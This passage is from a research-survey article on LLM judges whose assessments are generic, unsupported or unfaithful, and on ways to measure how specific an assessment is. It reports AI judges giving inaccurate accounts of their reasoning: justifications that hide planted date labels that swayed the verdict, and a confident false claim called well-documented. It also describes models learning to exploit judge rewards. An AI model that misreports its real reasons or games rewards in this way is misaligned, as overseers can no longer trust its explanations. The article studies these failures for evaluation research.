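# Detecting and constraining generic or unsupported verdicts from LLM judges

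## What an LLM judge produces, and how its assessment can be generic or unsupported

An LLM judge is a large language model asked to score, label or compare texts, usually ones written by other language models. Developers use judges because human review is slow. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak point out in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) that a deployed system can produce several thousand texts in seconds, while reviewing that many takes expert annotators a lot of work. Many judges also explain their grades, but the explanations are often vague enough to fit almost any text, and some cite evidence that is missing from the text or irrelevant to the grade.

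### What goes in and what comes out

An LLM judge receives the text, pair of texts or transcript to be judged, along with any source material that the text had to respect. It also receives a rubric, the written criteria and score descriptions that it has to apply. Rubrics differ a good deal in how finely they divide the assessment. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey, separates holistic rubrics, with one overall judgement, from analytic rubrics, with a score on each of several dimensions, and atomic rubrics, which break quality down into yes-or-no questions. For a summary, a holistic question might be how good it is on a scale from 1 to 5, and an atomic question might be whether every number in it also appears in the source.

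An LLM judge returns a verdict (a score, label or choice) and, if prompted for one, a rationale, the text it gives as its reasons. Together they make up the assessment. *JudgeStealer* (2026) contrasts LLM judges with reward models, which usually give no explanation and take their criteria from training data instead of a prompt. Generative reward models share features of both, since they write reasons before giving a preference, and developers use their preferences to train other models.

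A judge can score one text at a time, pick the better of two, or put a longer list in order. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) writes the comparison of two texts as a function:

f(i, r_m, r_n) → s, with s ∈ {m, n}

Here i is the instruction, r_m and r_n are the two responses, and s is the one that the judge picks. The function has no term for the judge's reasons, but *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that returns a verdict v and, optionally, a rationale ρ. Accuracy, the usual measure of a judge, is the share of items on which v matches the right answer, so it is the same whatever ρ contains.

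An LLM judge's verdict can depend on whether it scores responses separately or compares them. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had the same models do both and counted the pairs on which the results conflicted, such as when a judge gave both responses a 4 but then preferred one. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the results conflicted on 23.32% of pairs. They attribute this mainly to the scoring scale, which has only five whole numbers and is often too coarse to show small differences in quality.

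Some judges also get a reference answer, a response that the evaluator already accepts as good. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), judges scored outputs one at a time from 1 to 5, and accuracy was measured by how often the output that people preferred got the higher score. Average accuracy across eleven open models was 67.8% without a reference and 73.6% with one.

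Kumar and colleagues found that the benefit depends on the task. They report balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of faulty texts that a judge flags and the share of sound ones that it leaves alone, so that 0.5 is chance. On questions with a single correct answer, a judge with no supporting material scored 0.645 and a judge with the reference 0.919. On news summaries, the original article brought the judge to 0.769, and a correct reference summary beside the article pulled it back down to 0.618. The share of correct sentences that the judge flagged went from 31% to 70%, probably because a sound summary can include things that the reference leaves out. (The news result comes from one corpus and one judge.)

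So a reference is a poor replacement for the source, and whether a verdict is supported depends on the source. Kumar and colleagues also asked three judges, whose prices differed by up to 17 times, whether claims were faithful to a document. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. A judge without the source can still write a confident rationale. In an example from *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), Qwen3-14B accepted "Steve Carell" as the answer to a question about a voice role that Johnny Depp had played, and added, "This is a well-documented fact." The same judge reversed its verdict when it was given web search results.

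The prompt behind such an assessment can be quite short. In one that *TrustJudge* reprints, the developer tells the model to act as an impartial judge of an assistant's reply, consider its helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, give a concise and objective explanation, and end with a score from 1 to 5 in square brackets. In the version for two replies, the developer asks for a "brief explanation" and adds that order, length and the assistants' names should not matter. Neither version requires the judge to quote anything. In the sample output, on two blog posts about Hawaii, the judge mentions a few details, such as the waterfalls in reply B. It then concludes that B is "more helpful, relevant, accurate, and detailed", repeating four of the prompt's six criteria without checking the accuracy of any statement about Hawaii.

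### One summary and four assessments

A small example makes it easier to see what can go wrong. The source is a three-sentence report of a drug trial:

> The trial enrolled 240 patients for 12 weeks. The drug reduced symptom scores by 18%. Hospital admissions did not differ between groups.

A language model has summarised it:

> In a 12-week trial of 240 patients, the drug reduced symptoms by 18% and cut hospital admissions.

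The last three words are wrong. Suppose that the judge has both texts and a rubric for accuracy from 1 to 5, under which a summary with a result that contradicts the source gets at most a 2. It might return any of these:

| Assessment | Rationale | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Clear and mostly accurate, but could be more detailed. | 4/5 |
| B | The words "halved hospital admissions" have no basis in the source. | 2/5 |
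| C | Accurate: "trial of 240 patients" matches the source. | 4/5 |
| D | According to the source, hospital admissions "did not differ between groups", so "cut hospital admissions" is wrong. | 2/5 |

Assessment A is generic because it would fit many other items equally well. Its rationale is defensible, since three of the four facts in the summary are right, which makes "mostly accurate" fair, and almost any summary could be more detailed. The other three assessments are specific because their content depends on this item. B is specific but still false, because the word "halved" doesn't appear in the summary. C quotes the summary correctly, but the number of patients is irrelevant to whether admissions fell and doesn't justify a score of 4. In D, both quotations are genuine, and the low score follows from the conflict between them.

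Someone who saw only the scores would group A with C and B with D. If the right score is 2, B counts as a success in an accuracy figure.

### Generic, unsupported, unfaithful

These are three separate defects, and an assessment can have any one of them without the other two.

A generic assessment can include the right score. If the judge had written "The summary contains an inaccuracy" and given 2/5, the source's third sentence would support the score, but the same rationale would fit any other inaccurate summary.

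A verdict is supported if it follows from evidence in the item. The same test applies to each claim in the rationale, and a verdict and its rationale can get different results. In C, the quotation is genuine but the verdict is unsupported. In B, the judge invented the claim, although the summary deserves the score it received.

Real judges produce assessments like C, and *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes an example. The paper compared judges' reasons with checklists drawn from the reasons of expert annotators. In one item, a user wanted adverts of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both picked the response that the experts preferred. o3 noted that the losing response broke the limit and never mentioned the product's name, and it matched three of the experts' four reasons. o3-mini matched none. It praised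 the winner for its heading, "Under 100 Characters", its emoji and its labelled options. The paper calls reasons of this kind superficial and vague. They are specific enough, since the heading and labels are in that response, but they don't establish that the adverts keep to the limit.

It is hard to say how often a judge reaches a correct verdict without supporting it. Li and colleagues took difficult items that a judge had answered correctly and had another model decide whether the rationale identified the relevant error or merely restated the verdict. 83.3% of the rationales from Gemini 2.5 Pro passed, compared with 44.4% from Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the samples were tiny, with 95% intervals of 50% to 100% for Pro and 11% to 78% for Flash. The checking model was also rather strict, rejecting about 13% of the rationales that a human annotator had accepted. The results are good evidence that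 correct verdicts can come with poor reasons, but only weak evidence about which judge is worse.

A judge may even write down the evidence against its own verdict. In an experiment in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), the judge listed the evidence for and against a claim, then ruled on the claim in the same exchange, with the list in its context. In most cases where it ruled for one side despite mixed evidence, it had already recorded the counterevidence in its own words.

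The remaining defect is an unfaithful rationale. A rationale is faithful if it states what actually led the judge to its verdict, and nobody can establish that by reading it. Even D may be unfaithful, because the judge might have given the 2 for the summary's length or for some label beside it, and mentioned hospital admissions only as a presentable reason. A could be faithful if the judge based the 4 only on a loose overall impression. B could also be faithful if the judge really did take "cut" to mean "halved" and marked the summary down for it.

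Experiments with planted labels show that such hidden influences exist, at least in somewhat older models. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six judges pairs of texts, each labeled with an invented date of 1950 or 2025, and then swapped only the dates. On factual answers, the swap changed the rate at which GPT-4o picked the first text by 30 percentage points. On creative writing, it changed Claude 3 Haiku's rate by 71 points. Neither judge's justifications ever mentioned the dates. An earlier study, *The Silent Judge* (2025), found the same preference for newer labels and a preference for texts labeled "human" over texts labeled "LLM".

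Two of the six judges mentioned the dates more often than the others did. On the factual answers, Gemma 3 27B mentioned them in 46% of its justifications and Qwen3 235B in 57%, yet their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. A judge can apparently disclose a bad reason and still base its verdict on it, so a faithful rationale does not guarantee a supported verdict.

### What this does to debugging, comparison and training

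A does not help a developer debug the summariser, because it names nothing to change. B sends the developer looking for a word that is not there. After reading C, the developer would leave the summary alone. D identifies three words to delete. But if D is unfaithful, the developer may delete them and find that the score does not change, because something else caused it.

An assessment can do more damage when a program acts on it without a person checking it first. Kumar and colleagues had a system revise its answers using a judge's feedback, but hid the whole task from the judge, including the constraints the answers had to satisfy. The share of constraints satisfied fell from 84% to 70%. It was 87% when the system was simply asked to revise, without feedback, and 90% when it was given an exact list of the failed constraints. The judge's feedback did nearly as much harm in a less harsh exploratory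 run, where the judge saw the user's request and lacked only the constraints.

Poor rationales matter even to someone who only needs correct verdicts to compare models, because they may be a sign that the judge picks winners by surface features. Wang and colleagues evaluated 19 models and found that o3 and o3-mini were about equally accurate as judges, but o3-mini scored almost 50% lower at matching the experts' reasons. Even the best models recovered only about 40% of those reasons. A judge that rewards headings and emoji will agree with the experts as long as the better responses also have better headings, but it might misrank a new model that answers correctly in plain text. Unfaithful rationales make this harder to catch. In the date experiment on factual answers, none of GPT-4o's justifications mentioned the dates, so an auditor could not have detected their influence by reading the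 justifications.

When a judge's verdict is used as a training reward, the model being trained learns to do more of whatever was rewarded. From verdicts like C's, a summariser would learn that it loses no reward for a false result if a correct figure appears nearby. A generic rationale does no direct harm if only the verdict enters the reward, but the developer can't tell from it what is being rewarded, and an unfaithful rationale misleads them about it. Rewarding the judge only for correct verdicts does not fix its rationales. When Wang and colleagues trained a generative reward model that way, its reasons moved further from the experts' reasons as training went on.

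## Why LLM judges write vague assessments

Most explanations for vague assessments come from research on text generation in general, and researchers have tested only some of them on judges. Those tests usually concern the judges' scores, because scores are much easier than rationales to compare with a right answer.

### Likely text

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. This favours wording that is probable in its context, and vague phrases are probable in many contexts. A judge could write "could be more detailed" about nearly any summary, so the phrase is fairly probable whatever the item is. In the drug-trial example, a complaint about hospital admissions becomes probable only if the model has detected the conflict between the two texts. Even then, dozens of possible wordings split that probability between them.

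Dialogue researchers ran into this problem years before LLM judges existed. In 2016 Jiwei Li and colleagues, in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, described systems that answered all kinds of messages with replies like "I don't know". Their remedy was to change how the system chose a reply. Instead of the reply T with the highest probability given the message S, it chose the one that maximised

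log p(T | S) − λ log p(T)

The second term penalises replies that are probable whatever the message is, and λ sets the size of the penalty. When λ is 1, the formula measures the mutual information between message and reply, which is how much you can learn about one from the other. The new objective produced more varied replies. If S is instead the item being judged and T the judge's rationale, the formula also describes fairly well what makes an assessment specific. But these were small systems trained on conversations, so the result isn't evidence about LLM judges.

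The same symptom appears when language models review scientific papers, which is a judging task. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, had GPT-5, Qwen3-VL-235B and Llama 4 Scout review 50 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and 31 papers from the journal Nature Communications. They told the models to avoid boilerplate and keep only their least generic points. They then searched the ICLR reviews for stock complaints that would suit almost any machine learning paper, such as calls for more comprehensive analysis or real-world datasets. Depending on the phrase, Llama used it in reviews of 9 to 37 of the 50 papers. This shows that a judge can fall back on stock phrases even when told not to, but it doesn't show the cause. Preference tuning or a poor grasp of the papers could explain the result as well as likelihood does.

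Llama's worst reviews look more like a breakdown in text generation. In 5 of the 31 journal reviews, it produced a run of short sentences of praise with no evidence. One review ended with 64 of them in a row, including "The study will make a significant contribution to the field." After several such sentences, the most likely continuation is probably another one. Fichtl and colleagues had already limited Llama's journal reviews to 2,000 tokens (word pieces) because longer ones consistently became repetitive. They report this failure only for Llama, one weak model from 2025, so the runs of praise are an extreme case and a poor guide to judges in general.

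### Preference tuning

After the first stage of training, developers usually tune a model on human preferences. People rate or compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write what the reward model scores highly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this narrows a model's output because people have a typicality bias: they favour familiar text even when it is no better. They write the reward for a response y to a prompt x as

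r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how good the response really is, π_ref(y | x) is the probability the model assigned to it before tuning, and ε is noise. If α is above zero, a response gets extra reward just for being typical.

To estimate α, *Verbalized Sampling* uses 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, so any difference in their helpfulness ratings had to come from something else. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from one untuned model and 0.65 using those from another, both clearly above zero. But part of α may reflect real quality other than correctness, since a well-organised response may be both more typical and more helpful.

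Even a modest α can have a large effect. Tuning normally includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. The ideal result of tuning is then

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally good responses, only the first factor makes a difference. If α is twice β, then γ is 3, and a response that was twice as probable as an equally good one before tuning is eight times as probable afterward.

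If a judge has many equally good ways to explain a 4 out of 5, tuning should therefore push it towards the most conventional one. This is an inference, since *Verbalized Sampling* tests stories, jokes, simulated dialogue, question answering and similar tasks, but not judging. The assumption of equal quality is also doubtful, because a rationale that names the actual error is better than one that doesn't. r_true should be higher for the better rationale, as long as the human raters checked the item closely enough to notice the difference.

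Tuned models also keep more variety than they normally show. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for five responses together with their probabilities, their creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as with an ordinary prompt. Fine-tuning on example responses doesn't reliably narrow output either. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), it can leave a model too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

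*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared how more than 70 models answered open-ended requests and found that models from different developers also gave strikingly similar answers. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports an average similarity of 81% between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. Both models wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a product description for phone cases.

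Some of this similarity is unavoidable, because two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and a style. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) measures how much by pairing answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and still finds a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. If the two measures are comparable, 81% is much less remarkable than it sounds.

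The models share mostly content. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) uses a scale on which a high score means that answers from two models are nearly as similar as two answers from one model. Similarity of meaning scored 0.905, while overlap in wording scored only 0.341 on one measure. If judges are like this too, a second judge from another developer may repeat the first one's vague complaint in different words. However, Jiang and colleagues' finding about judges concerns their scores, which matched human ratings less well when the human raters disagreed about a response.

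### Leniency

A judge that approves of nearly everything rarely has to name a fault. The clearest recent figures come from *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026), a study of how language models explain denied requests. In one case, a family applies for public housing in the United States. Its assets are over the limit and it owns a suitable home, and either fact is enough for a denial. A model correctly explains that the assets are too high, but if the family reduces them and applies again, it is denied again because of the home. The rules are explicit, so a program can determine exactly which explanations name enough problems that fixing them would change the decision.

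Three judges (GPT-6 Luna, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B) each rated 2,800 of these explanations. In a single call per explanation, they scored from 1 to 5 whether the stated reasons were true, whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request allowed, and how good the explanation was overall. They gave 84%, 87% and 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 for the truth of the stated reasons, but those ratings barely separated useful explanations from useless ones. Their AUROC, roughly the chance that a useful explanation gets a higher rating than a useless one, was between 0.56 and 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing.

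Most of the explanations were true, including the one about the family's assets, and a judge asked about truth should pass them, so the high ratings alone do not prove leniency. More worryingly, the ratings were barely related to whether an explanation named a reason that had really caused the denial (0.54 to 0.56). Even this isn't a pure measure of leniency, because some explanations that failed this test may have been true but incomplete.

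Arunkumar also tried asking one question per call, with GPT-6 Luna and 700 of the explanations. The AUROC of the rating for whether the request would be allowed barely changed, from 0.96 to 0.97, but that of the overall quality rating fell from 0.94 to 0.89. Part of the quality rating's accuracy had apparently come from answering the more precise question just before it. These figures don't show whether the truth ratings would change too. The judges returned only numbers, so the study can show lenient verdicts but not vague rationales.

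Leniency and vagueness appear together in the peer reviews. The table gives the scores for the ICLR submissions and the number of reviews with stock praise, such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution".

| Reviewer | Mean score out of 10 | Accepted minus rejected papers | Reviews with stock praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.8 | 0.87 | 16 of 50 |
| Qwen3 | 7.9 | 0.09 | 21 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.9 | −0.03 | 47 of 50 |
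| Human | 4.3 | 1.53 | 44 of 192 |

All three models gave higher scores than the human reviewers did. Qwen3 and Llama scored rejected papers about as highly as accepted ones, but GPT-5 still ranked the papers somewhat as people did, with a correlation of 0.62.

Generosity may lead to vagueness because praise tends to be less specific than criticism. When Fichtl and colleagues matched points from the models' reviews with points from human ones, a single broad compliment from Llama matched six separate human observations, so they decided to compare only weaknesses. Human reviewers listed 2.3 weaknesses for every strength, while Llama listed 0.6, so much more of Llama's text was praise. But a model that hadn't understood a paper might be both generous and vague, without one causing the other.

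Telling a judge to be stricter lowers its scores. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, a University of Idaho blog post, Overton had GPT-OSS 120B rate four models' explanations on nine criteria. Relevance averaged 5.00 out of 5 for every model. Adding three lines about being a harsh but fair evaluator lowered most of the averages by less than half a point and left relevance practically unchanged. Overton had no human ratings for comparison, so the harsher scores may be no more accurate.

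### What the prompt asks for

Many rubrics don't require any details specific to the item being judged. If the criteria are helpfulness, relevance and depth, a judge can call the text helpful, relevant and deep, much as the judge of the two Hawaii posts did. Llama's runs of praise may similarly echo its prompt, which included the journal's guidelines. These mention significance for the field and work that is "suitable for publication", and both ideas recur in the praise.

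The coarse scales discussed in *TrustJudge* may contribute to vague assessments, because a judge can give two texts the same score without working out how they differ. But more levels don't guarantee finer distinctions. The ICLR prompt had ten levels, each with its own description, and the scores from Qwen3 and Llama still clustered around 8.

In the denied-requests study, GPT-6 Luna's verdicts were much more accurate when the question was more precise. Its AUROC was 0.62 when the question was whether the reasons were true and 0.97 when it was whether changing the named facts would get the request allowed. To answer the second question, a judge has to apply the rules to the particular case. The comparison favors the second question a little, because the study counts an explanation as good if changing those facts could work, which is nearly the same test. A precise question was also not enough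 for Qwen3.8-27B, which reached only 0.67 on the second question. And GPT-6 Luna still reached 0.89 on the quality question, which was very broad, when that question was asked alone.

The effect of a broad prompt on written reasons is easier to see in the models that wrote the explanations. By default, Arunkumar asked them for two to four sentences on why the request was denied. Adding a sentence that asked for every rule or missing permission behind the denial raised the share of useful explanations by 0.14 to 0.61 for all 14 open models that had been below 0.90. In a separate test with invented rules, two models could find the reasons but usually left them out by default. Gemma-3-12B gave at least two complete reasons in 34% of its explanations by default and 71% when asked for every rule, while Llama-3.1-8B went from 20% to 75%.

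When Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B gave only one reason, they agreed with each other on it in 73% to 82% of cases, about twice the rate expected from random choice. They tended to pick the most striking reason, such as sending data to an unknown domain. This is some evidence that models converge when they explain decisions, as well as when they write product descriptions.

Lifting a limit of two to four sentences increased the share of useful explanations from three models by 0.10 to 0.25, so a judge prompt that asks for a "brief explanation" may be discouraging detail. Asking the same models to tell the person exactly what would need to change made almost no difference. All of these models were explaining a decision that a program had made, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence about how judges explain their own verdicts.

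### What the judge can see

A judge can't cite material it hasn't received. Kumar and colleagues found that judges without the source document were not much better than chance at checking claims against it. The effect of missing material on rationales is less clear. Fichtl and colleagues gave the models at most five figures per paper, although the papers averaged 13 to 17, and removed the reference lists from all the journal papers and 16 of the ICLR ones. The models also had no web search. Requests for additional citations made up 1% or less of the models' recommendations and 4% of the human reviewers'. The cuts may be part of the reason, but missing material can't fully explain vague rationales, because GPT-5 received exactly the same inputs as Llama and pointed to particular figures, tables and sections far more often.

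In one condition, Arunkumar removed the source, so the models saw the request and the decision but not the rules. The share of useful explanations from Gemma-4-31B fell from 0.97 to 0.58, and in the housing cases from 1.00 to 0.15. Smaller models named a true cause less often without the rules, but some of them gave more useful explanations. This is good evidence that a missing source makes explanations less accurate, but it is still a guess that it makes them vaguer.

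The evidence that long inputs cause vague assessments is weaker. A judge might well lose track of details in a 15,000-word paper and fall back on general remarks, but the closest evidence concerns the number of things to mention, not the length of the text. Explanations from the smaller open models were useful 59% of the time when a denial had two independent reasons, and 12% of the time when it had four or more.

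### Training on the verdict alone

If a judge's training rewards only correct verdicts, a vague rationale gets the same reward as a precise one whenever the verdict is the same. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports that a generative reward model's reasons moved away from those of experts during such training, though they might have become wrong or irrelevant rather than vague. A judge may also leave its real reason out of the rationale, as when some judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits* picked a text because of its date label. It then has to give another reason, and a general remark fits any text.

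### Whether stronger judges are less vague

Stronger judges seem to be less vague, though the direct evidence is thin. Each stock complaint appeared in Llama's reviews of 9 to 37 of the 50 ICLR papers, compared with 2 to 24 for Qwen3 and 0 to 8 for GPT-5. GPT-5 also raised 46% of the concerns in human reviews that the researchers classified as essential, while Qwen3 raised 26% and Llama 22%. But GPT-5's reviews of ICLR papers averaged about 3,400 words, compared with about 450 for human reviewers, and much of its lead over individual human reviewers disappeared after a correction for length.

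Qwen3 made fewer stock complaints, but it was not a better judge of quality, since its scores were as inflated as Llama's. It also padded the ICLR form's field for ethical problems, typically writing over 1,000 characters that restated the conference's policy, although "No ethics review needed" is a complete answer. A comparison of only three models, all from 2025, cannot separate the effect of general ability from that of other differences in training.

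Using another LLM judge to check how well reviews support their claims doesn't help much. Fichtl and colleagues had GPT-5 rate all the reviews on this. It gave its own reviews an average of 5.0 out of 5 and the human reviews of ICLR papers an average of 2.5. GPT-5's reviews did contain more references to the papers, but a model's ratings of its own work are unreliable.

In the denied-requests study, which covers newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each gave useful explanations for 99% of denials with several reasons, while the smallest open models, with 8 to 21 billion parameters, ranged from 23% to 70%. Across 15 models, the results closely tracked a general index of ability, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Reasoning before the answer also raised the scores of four open models from between 0.40 and 0.77 to between 0.89 and 0.99. These results measure completeness, which is only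 a rough guide to specificity because an explanation can mention too few reasons without being vague.

As a judge in that study, GPT-6 Luna was far better than Qwen3.8-27B at predicting whether an explanation would help, but only slightly stricter about whether the reasons were true.

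## Measuring whether an assessment is specific to its item

The comparison of GPT-5, Qwen3 and Llama as reviewers relied partly on counts of stock complaints and of references to figures and tables. Such counts are the easiest way to measure whether an assessment is specific to its item. An evaluator can also attach the assessment to a different item and see whether it fits just as well, or estimate how much more probable its wording becomes when a language model is given the item. Most research on these measures concerns reviews of scientific papers, where the paper is the item and the review is the assessment. None of these measures directly tests whether the assessment is true.

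### Counting words and references

A program can count how many phrases from a list of stock phrases appear in an assessment, but choosing the phrases is hard. *PeerCheck* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists the topical words used most in reviews of machine learning papers by GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and human reviewers. "Theoretical" came first for all three models and "methods" for people. But "methods" is no more specific than "theoretical", so frequent words, or words that models prefer, aren't necessarily signs of a vague review.

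The same problem affects lists of words typical of AI writing. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026) lists the 100 adjectives and 100 adverbs that AI overuses most in peer reviews. In reviews for ICLR 2024, the probability that a sentence contained "meticulous" rose 34.7-fold. Such a list helps estimate how much of a set of reviews came from language models, but it doesn't measure whether a remark is specific to the paper under review. For example, "the meticulous ablation in Table 3" is specific whether a person or a model wrote it.

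An evaluator can also use a program to search for phrases that the same judge repeats across unrelated items. If a phrase occurs in n of N assessments, log₂(N/n) is a reasonable measure of how distinctive it is. Llama 4 Scout used its most common stock complaint in 37 of 50 reviews, which gives that complaint a weight of 0.4, whereas a phrase in only one review would get 5.6. This method can miss stock complaints that the judge paraphrases.

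Other programs count signs of specificity. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ActReview*, trained a model to write review comments and scored each text y as

Spec(y) = L(y) + 0.5 T(y) + 0.3 Q(y)

L is the number of references to a place in the paper, such as Section 3 or Figure 2. T is the number of different terms in capitals, such as RCT, and Q is the number of numeric expressions, including percentages. When a response contains several criticisms, the program scores each one and takes the average.

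The score has no upper limit and no correction for length. Any run of two or more capital letters counts as a technical term, so "NOT" counts but "hospital admissions" doesn't. The program doesn't check claims against the paper, so a complaint that Table 4 leaves out the RCT scores at least 1.5 even if the paper has no Table 4.

Ma and colleagues' results suggest that the score can fall while quality rises. Their model averaged 0.96 after learning from example comments and only 0.57 after a further stage of reinforcement learning, although the paper's text lists specificity among the improvements. Over that further stage, GPT-5.4's ratings of the criticisms, under a rubric written for each item, rose from 0.59 to 0.65. Those ratings aren't independent evidence, because GPT-5.4 also supplied much of the training reward.

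Human comparisons are a better check. Annotators compared the final model's criticisms with those of other systems for "specificity and grounding" on 200 items. Counting ties as half wins, the final model won 66% of comparisons with DeepReviewer-14B, a specialised reviewing model, and 56% of those with GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 was therefore the stronger opponent, but it scored lower on the formula (0.31, compared with 0.39 for DeepReviewer).

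In *PRAIB*, Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) used a simpler count to compare models with people. Their program counts a review's references to figures, tables, sections, equations, theorems, page numbers and similar elements of the manuscript. They ran it on human reviews of 1,000 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, and on five models' reviews of the same papers. For the 2025 papers, they also measured what share of the weaknesses in the human reviews each model covered. The density of references in the table is the average number of references divided by the average review length.

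| Reviewer | References per review | Tokens per review | References per 1,000 tokens | Human-noted weaknesses covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.26 | 532 | 4.2 | – |
| OpenReviewer | 2.77 | 678 | 4.1 | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.96 | 1,120 | 4.4 | 84% |
| GPT-5 | 2.47 | 1,449 | 1.7 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.84 | 637 | 1.3 | 70% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.74 | 898 | 0.8 | 77% |

Neither the number nor the density of references in a review is a good guide to whether the reviewer found the right problems. GPT-5 made slightly more references per review than people did, but its reviews were almost three times as long, so its references were much sparser. It still covered the largest share of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified, perhaps partly because it listed nearly twice as many weaknesses as they did. Gemma made the fewest references but covered slightly more of those weaknesses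 than OpenReviewer, a model tuned for reviewing. Gemma was also used to judge coverage, so its figure may be too high.

Żurawicki and colleagues defend the count as an interpretable proxy for how well a review is grounded in the paper. It is a rather rough proxy, since its correlation with the ratings of an evaluator trained on human annotations was 0.39 for generated reviews and 0.30 for human ones. It is also easy to inflate. Switching from a prompt with the conference's guidelines to an extended prompt multiplied the number of references by 1.2 to 5.5, depending on the model, and there is no reason to think that the reviews were that much better grounded.

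The count is even less reliable for a single review. Human reviews for ICLR before 2024 averaged 2.58 references with a standard deviation of 3.74, so many reviewers must have made few references or none.

Two further measures in *PRAIB* go slightly beyond counting. One uses a small language model to classify whether a review engages with the paper's mathematics. 76% of GPT-5's reviews did, compared with 43% of human reviews. GPT-5 also engaged with the mathematics in about two thirds of the papers whose human reviewer had not. This could mean that GPT-5's reviews covered things people missed, or that they discuss equations whether or not they matter.

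For the other measure, a program looks up a review's citations in bibliographic databases to test whether the cited works exist. Four of the five models gave no citations in a format the program could recognise. The program confirmed only 35% of the citations in human reviews, so it probably misses many real works.

Instead of counting, a developer could ask a language model which comments are vague, as in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), but a count at least shows exactly why a text got its score.

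### Attaching the assessment to another item

A swap test follows directly from the definition of a generic assessment. If m(a, i) is how well assessment a fits item i, on a scale from 0 to 1, then its specificity is

m(a, i) − the average of m(a, j) over other items j

A rationale that fits its own item and no others scores 1, and one that fits every item scores 0.

It is difficult to measure how well an assessment fits its item. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, did this by comparing GPT-4's feedback with human reviews. They had GPT-4 write feedback on 3,096 papers from Nature journals and 1,709 ICLR submissions. GPT-4 then extracted the criticisms from its own feedback and from the human reviews, and matched those that made the same point. GPT-4 matched criticisms too leniently, so the researchers kept only the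 matches it rated as strongly related. Against human annotations, extraction had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false results) of 0.97, and matching scored 0.82.

Their measure of fit was the hit rate,

|A ∩ B| / |A|

where A is the set of criticisms from GPT-4 and B is the set from one human reviewer. They calculated it first for feedback and reviews of the same paper, and then after a shuffle. For the Nature journals, the shuffle paired each paper's feedback with a human review of another paper from the same journal and broad field. For ICLR, the other paper came from the same year. If GPT-4 had written only generic feedback, the hit rate should hardly have changed.

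| | Same paper | After the shuffle | Two human reviewers, same paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature journals | 30.85% | 0.43% | 28.58% |
| ICLR | 39.23% | 3.91% | 35.25% |

The hit rate fell almost to zero for the Nature journals and by 90% for ICLR. This evidence is older and comes from a model that received only about the first 6,500 tokens of each paper, but it refutes the claim that language models write only generic feedback. More matches survived the shuffle at ICLR, probably because ICLR papers belong to one field and attract similar complaints. For example, GPT-4 was about 2.2 times as likely as people to ask for experiments on more datasets, a request that can apply to many machine learning papers.

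However, most of GPT-4's criticisms matched nothing in a given human review even before the shuffle, and the test provides very little information about those. If GPT-4 makes a generic remark that human reviewers don't bother to make, it matches nothing in either condition, so GPT-4 could have written many such remarks and still passed.

The test is also rather easy when the swapped papers are on different subjects. A request to "test the protein model on more datasets" would not match a review of a paper about bird migration, even though only the word "protein" ties it to its own paper.

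People who received the feedback found it less specific than these figures might suggest. A comment can be clearly about one particular paper and still be too imprecise for its author to act on. Of the 308 researchers Liang and colleagues surveyed after they had tried the system on their own papers, 31% thought the feedback was at least as specific as that of peer reviewers. Another 33% thought it was less specific than that of many reviewers but more specific than that of some. One respondent called the reasons for rejection "too vague and not domain specific".

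An evaluator who has no human reviews can use a matching game instead. A person or a model sees an assessment together with, say, ten items and picks the one it was about. If the assessment is fully generic, the success rate would be 10%. This test is easy to run on LLM judges because it doesn't require knowing the correct verdicts, but the result depends heavily on how similar the ten items are. Ten summaries of the same drug trial would be much harder to tell apart than ten summaries of different trials.

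### Measuring how much the wording depends on the item

Information theory offers a measure that doesn't need a separate decision about fit. For an assessment a of an item i, it is

log₂ p(a | i) − log₂ p(a)

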